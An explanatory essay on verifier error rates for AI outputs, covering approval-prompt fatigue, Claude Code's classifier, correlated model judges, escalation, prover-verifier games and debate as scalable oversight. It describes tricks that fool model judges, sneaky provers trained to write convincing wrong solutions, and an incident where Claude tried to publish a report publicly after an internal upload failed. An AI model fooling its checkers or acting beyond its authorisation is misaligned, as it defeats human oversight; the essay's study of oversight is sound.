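A strict test suite protects a project only if maintainers use it. Of the two suites compared earlier, the strict one has f = 1% and r = 30%, and the lenient one has f = 10% and r = 5%. If maintainers merge a share b of patches without running the strict suite, the project's effective false acceptance rate is b + (1 − b) × 1%. Once b exceeds about 9%, the project merges more bad patches than it would with the lenient suite, and it still rejects more good ones. This assumes that nobody skips the lenient suite and that patches that skip the strict one are no better than the rest.

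Companies that make or run static analysers learned from their users that too many false warnings make a tool less useful. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), which describes selling the bug finder Coverity, reports that trouble started when more than about 30% of warnings were false. People ignored the tool, then dismissed complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) counts a warning as false if the developer did nothing about it, even if it was technically right. By that definition, Google wanted fewer than 10% of warnings to be false for checks that ran during code review. Both figures are shares of warnings, whereas a false rejection rate is the share of good work that is rejected.

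Trębacz and colleagues give the same reason for making OpenAI's code reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer spurious comments: people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want the reviewer to post a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, the reviewer should comment when the bug has more than a 37.5% chance of being real. Even a correct comment can take more time than it saves, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

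When the reviewer comments, authors change their code 52.7% of the time. By Google's definition, nearly half of the reviewer's comments would therefore count as false alarms, far above the 10% limit. Yet more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive, perhaps because it comments on only some pull requests. It commented on 36% of those that Codex wrote alone. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use to train coding models, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer's trust is at stake.

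Many people bypass approval prompts that interrupt their work. Without auto mode, Claude Code by default asks the user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. If those approvals are correct, 97 of every 100 prompts delay a good action. About 48% of active command-line users have written a rule that allows almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

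People who keep the prompts on may also stop reading them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, so manual approval had a false acceptance rate of 86%, even though a person saw every command. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

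The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The company's data on real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

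Habit may not be the whole explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may be wrong more often, but people may also pay more attention to a few important questions than to many trivial ones.

These reasons for leniency apply only where someone can bypass the gate. If the server refuses any patch that fails the tests, annoyed maintainers have to fix the tests or the patch. If the gate only discards a coding model's failed attempts and requests more, no person sees the rejections, so nobody gets frustrated by them.

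### Good work on hard problems

False rejections can concentrate on the hardest problems. In the most striking example from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a group of model verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

These figures come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who used 15 language models both to answer questions and to check answers. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning exercises. A problem counted as hard if the models rarely solved it. The checking model saw the problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key, and reasoned before giving its verdict. As problems got harder, the models rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend.

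Zhou and colleagues read the verifiers' reasoning and found one cause of false rejections. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the proposed one, so when its own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved this kind of mistake.

If a reviewer misunderstands a fault in this way, retries may not help, because the reviewer may reject every correct patch and accept one based on the same misunderstanding. In the study, the acceptance rate for correct answers also varied more among hard problems, so for some of them it was much lower than the average.

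The same can happen with actions. Claude Code's classifier blocks 0.4% of good actions on average. If all of these blocks fell on an unusual 1% of good actions, such as changes to servers that the classifier does not recognise, it would block 40% of them. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in use, and users have to add their other systems. A team with an unusual setup may therefore have far more than 0.4% of its good actions blocked.

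Verifiers probably also make more errors when requests are ambiguous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a small stress test that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what was authorised (81%). The report is second-hand and a model did the initial labelling, but the results are consistent with the expectation that error rates measured on routine work understate those on difficult cases.

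When wrongful rejections are concentrated on hard problems, that is a good reason to improve the verifier or consult a person, but a weaker reason to make the verifier more lenient, because hard problems also produce more bad work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches for hard faults are good, and the verifier rejects 49% of good patches (r) and accepts 5% of bad ones (f). It accepts 51 good patches and 45 bad ones. Removing it would recover the other 49 good patches but let in 855 more bad ones. That is worth doing only if losing a good patch does more than 17 times as much harm as merging a bad one. Most patches would not meet that standard, but a lone proof of an important theorem might, since readers can take their time checking it and a wrong one does little damage.

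### When the rejection does the damage

Rejecting an output is safe only if nothing bad happens without it. Suppose attackers are already using a security hole, and the coding model proposes a fix. Let A again be the harm from a false acceptance and R the harm from a false rejection. If leaving the hole open does nine times as much harm as merging a bad fix, the threshold A/(A + R) falls to 10%, and the project should merge any fix with more than a 10% chance of being correct, even if it is probably wrong. This holds only if the maintainers can quickly undo a bad fix. One that deletes data or opens a second hole would raise A, and so raise the threshold.

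R also depends on how soon the model can try again, so a strict gate can be acceptable even in an emergency if retries are fast. If 30% of the coding model's patches are good, it needs 3.3 tries on average to write a good one. With r = 30%, it needs 4.8 tries on average to get a good one accepted. At ten minutes a try, the false rejections add about a quarter of an hour. If each try waits a day for review, the hole stays open almost a day and a half longer.

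A rejected agent may also do something worse than what it first proposed. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier stopped it. The drive caused that failure, but a gate that wrongly blocked the upload could have had the same effect. A false rejection can therefore lead to a worse action, which the gate may miss. Claude Code's gate missed 17% of the real actions in its test that overstepped.

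When a filter wrongly withholds a model's answer, the harm depends on what the user does next. For example, a parent might ask whether the tablets a child has swallowed are dangerous, and the filter might block the answer because the question resembles one about self-harm. If the parent then calls a doctor, they lose only a minute. But they may wait or trust a worse source. The model's developer will probably never find out, because the parent does not know what the answer would have been and may not complain.

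Published results suggest that strict filters need not refuse much overall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters on a chat model's inputs and outputs increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic. Like Claude Code's 0.4%, this is an average. If all the extra refusals fell on the 2% of questions closest to the forbidden subjects, the filters would refuse 19% of those.

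In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested how strict an output filter could be. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier rejected continuations it flagged as possibly describing an injury. The researchers could set the threshold very conservatively without a significant loss of quality in the continuations that passed. Fiction is an unusually favourable case, because a story can continue in countless harmless ways and a filter can reject most of them and still leave good ones. The parent's question, by contrast, has few useful answers, and a filter that rejects anything on the subject will reject all of them.

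## Can both error rates be lowered at once?

Raising the threshold on a verifier's scores only moves the verifier to another point on the same ROC curve, because the scores contain no more information than before. Lowering both error rates requires a better curve, which takes new information. This could come from a second verifier that catches different mistakes, a more reliable check for doubtful cases, or evidence that the generator submits with its output.

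### Combining verifiers

Suppose two verifiers each have f = 5% and r = 10%, and their errors are independent. If the project merges only patches that both accept, a bad patch gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so f falls to 0.25%. A good patch passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so r rises to 19%. If the project instead merges any patch that either verifier accepts, r falls to 1% and f rises to 9.75%. If the two verifiers always make the same mistakes, both rules leave f at 5% and r at 10%.

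Neither rule lowers both rates, but the pair still offers a better tradeoff between them than one verifier. To reach f = 0.25% with a single verifier, the project could merge a random twentieth of the patches that the verifier accepts, but it would lose 95.5% of the good ones. Requiring both verifiers to accept a patch reaches the same f and loses only 19%. With three independent verifiers, a majority vote lowers both rates.

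Real verifiers usually make some of the same errors. The right-hand column of the table assumes that all the verifiers give the same verdict on a random 40% of patches and err independently on the rest.

| Rule | Independent errors: f / r | Partly shared errors: f / r |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 5% / 10% | 5% / 10% |
| Two verifiers, both must accept | 0.25% / 19% | 2.15% / 15.4% |
| Two verifiers, either may accept | 9.75% / 1% | 7.85% / 4.6% |
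| Majority of three | 0.73% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 5.7% |

If 300 of 1,000 patches are good, requiring two acceptances instead of one raises precision from 88.5% to 99.3% when the verifiers' errors are independent, but only to 94.4% when the errors are partly shared. With partly shared errors, a majority vote can never bring the false acceptance rate (f) below 2% or the false rejection rate (r) below 4%, however many verifiers vote.

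### How many independent votes does a panel have?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of language models overlap. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

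k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, in the sense that its average error rate is as variable as theirs would be. Kohli found a ρ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other language datasets and one set of preference judgements, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, a project would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

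Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The stable vote-counting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi mention another method, which models the shared causes of judges' errors and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

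Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a panel that disagrees with the annotators about them is not clearly wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli warns that the correlation between judges may be different in code review.

A second study tested newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two different prompts, and its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

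| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel worth the fewest independent judges had the most accurate majority vote, because its members were so accurate individually. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the number of independent judges a panel is worth does not predict its accuracy. The number does help explain why the second and third strong judges added so little to the first. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

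The errors of a strong model and a small open one were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A weaker verifier of a different kind may therefore add more information than another strong one of the same kind, but a simple majority vote doesn't always use that information well. The mixed panel did worse than the three strong judges on these pairs but better on a set of safety questions, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%.

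These correlations combine false acceptances with false rejections, so a project cannot use them to calculate f or r for its own pair of verifiers. It can instead run both verifiers on known bad patches and count how many both accept. A test suite and a model reviewer probably share fewer errors than two model reviewers, because the suite runs the code and the reviewer reads it. But if the fault report leaves out a requirement, both may accept a patch that doesn't meet it.

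### When a majority vote lowers precision

If most judges would accept a patch, a majority vote makes its acceptance nearly certain, whether the patch is good or bad. Iyengar proves that a vote lowers a gate's precision exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

In one of Iyengar's examples, restated for patches, the bad patches fall into two groups. The reviewer accepts those in the first group, which makes up 60% of bad patches, 75% of the time, and those in the second group 5% of the time. A single reading therefore accepts 47% of bad patches, while a majority vote over many readings accepts 60%. If the reviewer always accepts 90% of good patches and always rejects the other 10%, voting has no effect on the good patches. Precision then falls from 56% to 50%, assuming 40% of all patches are good. In a second example, the reviewer has a 60% chance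 of accepting each good patch on a single reading. Voting raises the acceptance rate for good patches from 60% to 100%, a larger increase than for bad patches, so precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Both patterns occur in practice. Iyengar compared one vote with the majority of nine, drawing a judge at random from a pool of eight for each vote. On MATH-500, where many wrong answers fool most of the judges, voting multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of right answers by 1.026. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but its average across problems and the share of problems solved barely changed.

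On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%. When the generator wrote 64 answers to each question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. Whether voting helps therefore depends on the questions as well as the judges, so a project has to test it on a labelled sample of its own outputs.

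### Escalating the uncertain cases

A project can also use a cheap verifier for the clear cases and a reliable one for the rest. Suppose a false acceptance costs A = 100, a false rejection costs R = 10, and a reliable check, such as a careful review by a maintainer, costs 2. If a patch is good with probability q, the expected cost is 100(1 − q) for accepting it, 10q for rejecting it, and 2 for sending it to the reliable check. Accepting has the lowest expected cost when q is above 98%, rejecting when q is below 20%, and the reliable check in between.

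Without the reliable check, the threshold rule would accept every patch that scores above 91% and reject the rest. Escalation lowers both error rates, because it rejects bad patches that score between 91% and 98% and accepts good ones that score between 20% and 91%. In general, if the check costs c, escalation is worthwhile for patches that score between c/R and 1 − c/A. This range exists only if c is below AR/(A + R), which is 9.1 here.

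Suppose a model reviewer sorts 1,000 patches into four groups, and its probabilities are accurate:

| Probability of being good | Good / bad patches | With escalation | Without escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 / 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 95% | 95 / 5 | Escalate | Accept |
| 47% | 94 / 106 | Escalate | Reject |
| 2% | 12 / 588 | Reject | Reject |

Escalating 300 patches reduces f from 0.9% to 0.1% and r from 35% to 4%. The total cost falls from 1,660 to 820, whereas checking all 1,000 patches would cost 2,000.

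This assumes that the reliable check makes no mistakes, which may be far from true if the check is a person clicking through prompts, as in Anthropic's study.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that a policy with two thresholds is optimal if the cheap verifier's scores are accurate probabilities. But the policy saves money only if many of those scores are close to 0 or 1. In the running example, a reviewer that gave every patch a 30% chance of being good would be accurate on average, but with the costs above the project would have to escalate all 1,000 patches.

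Because real scores are often inaccurate, Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user sets a cap α on the share of bad outputs that the gate wrongly accepts and a cap β on the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. The algorithm escalates every output that scores between the thresholds and a random sample of the others. When the reliable check finds a bad output that scored above the upper threshold, that threshold rises by a step proportional to 1 − α. When it finds a bad output that scored below the upper threshold, that threshold falls by a step proportional to α. These steps balance when a share α of the bad outputs score above the upper threshold. Good outputs move the lower threshold in the corresponding way. If the algorithm checks one in ten outputs in some score range, each check in that range counts ten times.

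With high probability, both error rates stay below their caps plus a margin that shrinks as outputs accumulate. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the generator or the cheap verifier, and it holds even if the generator adapts to earlier verdicts. However, the margin shrinks slowly. With spot checks on 10% of the clear cases, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is about 10 percentage points after 10,000 bad outputs and 0.9 points after a million. A project that sets α at 1% would therefore have a proven limit of about 11% after 10,000 bad outputs and 2% after a million, although the actual rate may be much closer to 1%.

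The guarantee also holds only if the reliable check is always right. It covers only the average over all outputs, so most of the permitted false acceptances could be changes to the login code. It does not limit the number of reliable checks either. If the initial scores were random and both caps were 1%, the algorithm would eventually escalate about 98% of outputs.

Kiyani and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku puzzles. A model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit could make the puzzle unsolvable.

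| Policy | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both caps at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both caps at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both caps at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

With both error rates capped at 1%, the algorithm solved almost as many puzzles as constant checking did, with 46% fewer checks. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where the low-compute scores were less decisive. The algorithm solved 60% of those problems with two reliable checks each, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. In tests with both caps at 15%, the actual error rates settled close to 15% on both tasks.

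### Appeals

In an appeal, a second verifier rechecks only the outputs that the first one rejected. The gate accepts whatever either verifier accepts, so the error rates are the same as for the "either" rule above, but the second verifier checks fewer outputs. Claude Code's two-stage classifier works like this, and its second stage lowers r but raises f.

An appeal verifier's acceptances are less reliable than the first verifier's because most of the outputs it checks are bad. In the running example, the test suite rejects 30 good patches and 665 bad ones. If an appeal verifier has the same error rates and makes independent errors, it accepts 27 of the good patches and 33 of the bad ones, so most successful appeals are mistakes. Appeals are then worthwhile only if losing a good patch does more harm than merging a bad one. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection,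 the appeal verifier's false acceptance rate has to be below about 0.45%. A project should therefore choose a second verifier that is much stricter than the first about bad patches, or one as reliable as the check used for escalation.

Appeals also give the generator a second verifier to fool. An answer matcher rejects a response that is just a colon, but Gupta and Joshi report that some model judges accept it. In one study they describe, single symbols and empty openings such as "Thought Process:" raised a judge's false acceptance rate to between 6% and 81% on average, depending on the model. A generator trained on the combined verdicts needs to find only one such trick, whereas it would have to fool both verifiers at once if both had to accept.

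Experiments with appeals in training have had mixed results. Rechecking rejected answers helped in *TinyV*, but other results are less clear. Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics with different sources of reward and measured their average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Model | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
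| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone did worse than the plain rules for three of the four models, possibly because the appeal verifier rewarded some wrong answers. When the researchers also used the appeals to estimate r for the forward correction, all four models did better than with the plain rules. An appeal verifier may therefore be more useful for measuring how often the first verifier is wrong than for overruling it.

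According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of second verifier matters too. Huang and colleagues found that adding a model as a second verifier to a rule-based checker raised the final score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. But when they used a judge fine-tuned for the task, its rewards began to diverge from the true accuracy of the model being trained around step 450.

### Demanding checkable evidence

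Instead of adding verifiers, a project can require the generator to submit evidence that is easy to check. If every patch must come with a formal proof that the new code meets a written specification, a proof checker will reject almost every patch that does not meet it. The false acceptance rate f then depends mainly on how many bad patches satisfy the specification, as in the earlier examples of faulty formal statements.

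However, r rises because the gate now also rejects good patches that the coding model cannot prove correct. Suppose the model can prove 40% of its good patches, and five of the 700 bad ones satisfy a faulty specification and come with valid proofs. The project merges 120 good patches and five bad ones, so f is 0.7% and r is 60%. A coding model that is better at writing proofs would lower r without raising f, unless it also proved more of the bad patches that the specification allows. The maintainers write and check specifications instead of reading patches, which saves effort if the specification is much shorter than the code or if many patches share it.

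Letting a model reviewer decide on the project's patches that lack proofs would be another appeal. If the reviewer has f = 5%, the gate as a whole would accept more than 5% of bad patches, and a generator could get around the proof checker by not submitting a proof. Sending the unproved patches to a reliable check instead keeps f low but requires more escalations.

Imperfect evidence can still be good enough for training. The system that translates answers into formal statements and proves them accepts some wrong answers, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as a source of rewards worked about as well as using an answer key for three models. One of them averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when trained with the proofs and 35.56 when trained with the key.

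Maintainers can demand evidence for rejections too. If a model reviewer has to back each objection with an input on which the patch fails, they can run the patch on that input and ignore the objection if the output is correct. This lowers r, but a bad patch will get through if the reviewer suspects a fault and cannot find an input that triggers it. Maintainers also have to know the right output for each input the reviewer submits, so this check depends on the specification too.

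## Can a verifier oversee a generator more capable than itself?

Suppose the coding model rewrites the project's database code in a way no maintainer could have devised. The tests cover only part of the change, so a maintainer has to judge the rest from the model's explanation. She may accept a bad patch because the explanation is persuasive, or reject a good one because she can't follow it. So f and r can both rise as the coding model improves, even if she judges as well as before. Researchers call work on how to supervise such systems scalable oversight.

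Explanations alone can make oversight worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Pointing out faults seems to help more. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. Prover-verifier games and debate both use a strong model's abilities to make checking easier for a weaker verifier.

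### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. The strong model, called the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The game aims for two conditions:

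- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same class of models.

This soundness condition is weaker than the one for interactive proofs because it covers only one class of provers. The completeness condition is stricter because a helpful prover that gets a problem wrong violates it, even if the verifier rightly rejects the solution.

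Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. If the verifier gave any credit to an incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would submit that solution and the verifier would lose. A verifier that anticipates this does best by giving incorrect solutions no credit. The theorem assumes that provers could write any solution, and the argument works only if the verifier can judge every solution correctly. The theorem therefore identifies a goal for training but doesn't show that a weak verifier can reach it.

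The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family as prover and verifier, on grade-school math problems with known answers. In the main runs, the prover's initial training took about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. Each round first trained a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against that verifier, so incorrect solutions that fooled one verifier became training data for the next.

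The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, its arithmetic was correct, but it misstated Shawna's age as five times Aliya's and so gave her father's age as 75.

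The verifiers became harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by attacking them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When it was a thousandth, two of the three kinds of prover still succeeded until the fourth round. The researchers say these attacks are far from a complete test.

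The size gap between verifier and prover could be too large or too small. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain either failure.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether the benefits extended to people by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and hard to follow, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much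 more often.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. If it holds, the game also produces a model that is increasingly good at deceiving people, who, unlike the verifier, are not retrained on each new trick.

These contractors were at a disadvantage mainly because of the time limit, since most adults can solve grade-school problems. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about people who could not solve the problem even with unlimited time. The method also needs an answer key during training, so its value for oversight depends on whether a model that learns to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers will also write them for problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used a single dataset and did not test this.

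### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Training with the prover-verifier game produced only half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the model trained with the game and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

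A gate may do better with a less accurate model if the reviewer can follow more of its right answers. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, but the reviewer can follow and accept only 60% of its right answers. The gate then delivers right answers to 48% of questions. If another model is right 60% of the time and the reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers, the gate delivers right answers to 54%. Which model is better also depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer accepts from each.

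Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could write up the solution for the verifier. Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver only for accuracy, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, without changing the answers. A sneaky translator, which saw the correct answer, tried to write convincing arguments for wrong answers. Completeness now required only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the solver's answer was correct.

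On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. The translator repeated the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so its accuracy had to be nearly the same. The solver and translator figures measure accuracy before the verifier judges the solutions. If the verifier rejects a correct translation because it can't follow it, that false rejection is also a legibility tax.

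Translation also makes the verifier's soundness more important. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and on those the faithful translator had to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that it then plays the same role as the sneaky translator. In theory, a sound verifier rejects both. In training, the translator wrote four versions of each solution. When the solver was wrong, a version that convinced the verifier more than average earned a negative reward no lower than about −1.7, while a less convincing version earned −2. The translator therefore still did better by being slightly more convincing than average.

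The ordinary game may also have scored low because its prover had to write a checkable solution without first reasoning in private, whereas the translator started from the solver's full reasoning. Kim and Lee mention this possibility. They used Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier, both far weaker than current models. The translations became shorter and more structured, but the study did not test whether people found them easier to check.

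### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A debater gains by pointing out the flaw in its opponent's wrong answer, so the judge does not have to find it. If a patch changes 5,000 lines and one debater says that a function deletes a record before saving it, the maintainer acting as judge can read only that function.

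Debaters can also break a claim down in stages. One model might claim that a patch is correct because each of its ten parts is correct. The opponent picks the part it considers wrong, the first model divides that into ten smaller claims, and so on. After five stages, the judge has to check only one of 100,000 possible claims. The debate is sound because the opponent can lead the judge to a false claim if the patch is bad, and complete because the first model can defend whichever claim the opponent picks if the patch is good.

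*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate, in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Their accuracy also rose as the debaters improved. But Kirchner and colleagues point out that these experiments mostly used questions about a story, with quotations from the text as evidence. The debaters' advantage was access to the story, and they were not necessarily better at reasoning than the judge. An earlier experiment in which people debated for judges with limited time found no benefit from debate.

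The judge must also be able to assess one step in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

An opponent may also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many plausible steps without knowing which one is false, and an honest opponent may be unable to find the false step.

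Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. If the opponent has to pick one range to dispute, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. The judge could run the same test here, but many questions have no such shortcut. Judges will accept false claims if they accept long arguments that nobody can fault, but rejecting such arguments means also rejecting true claims that need them.

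Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, so it no longer has to identify the false one. The prover then challenges a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These figures are consistent with one false claim among the 1,000, and the prover can't show that any figure is wrong unless it can locate the factor.

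The same tactic can defeat a true claim. If the number were prime, every probability should be 100%, but a debate may be unable to distinguish 100% from 99.9%. If the 1,000 claims were independent and each had a probability of 99.9%, the probability that all of them are true would be 37%. To preserve completeness, the protocol therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities shift slightly. An honest debater can then win using about as much computing power as its opponent. The assumption resembles the robustness that Chen, Kalai and Xi require for their spot checks, and it excludes arguments that fail if any one of many steps is false. The guarantee is proved mathematically, but its practical value depends on how many important claims have stable arguments.

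### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Debate ends with questions to a human judge, who may answer some of them wrongly. Asking more questions averages out random errors but does not correct a consistent misconception.

A post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a debate protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such replacement.

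This protects soundness because if Alice's argument for a false claim depends on the judge's misconceptions, Bob can replace the judge's wrong answers with correct ones, and her argument fails.

Completeness suffers because Bob can also replace correct answers. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's argument that a patch is safe needs 20 particular answers, Bob can defeat it by replacing one of them. To be sure of winning, she might need 101 separate arguments that share no questions. A comment on the post makes the same point with an oracle that determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers, so Bob can replace them all, and Alice loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle. Whether a patch fixes a particular fault may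 also depend on very few judgements.

ε also depends on how often each question comes up. A maintainer might be wrong about 0.1% of the questions that arise in ordinary work. If debaters learn to steer every debate towards those questions, she will be wrong nearly every time. Researchers can instead define ε over the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which they can observe. They still have to assume how many of those questions the judge gets wrong, and the questions may change whenever the debaters receive more training.

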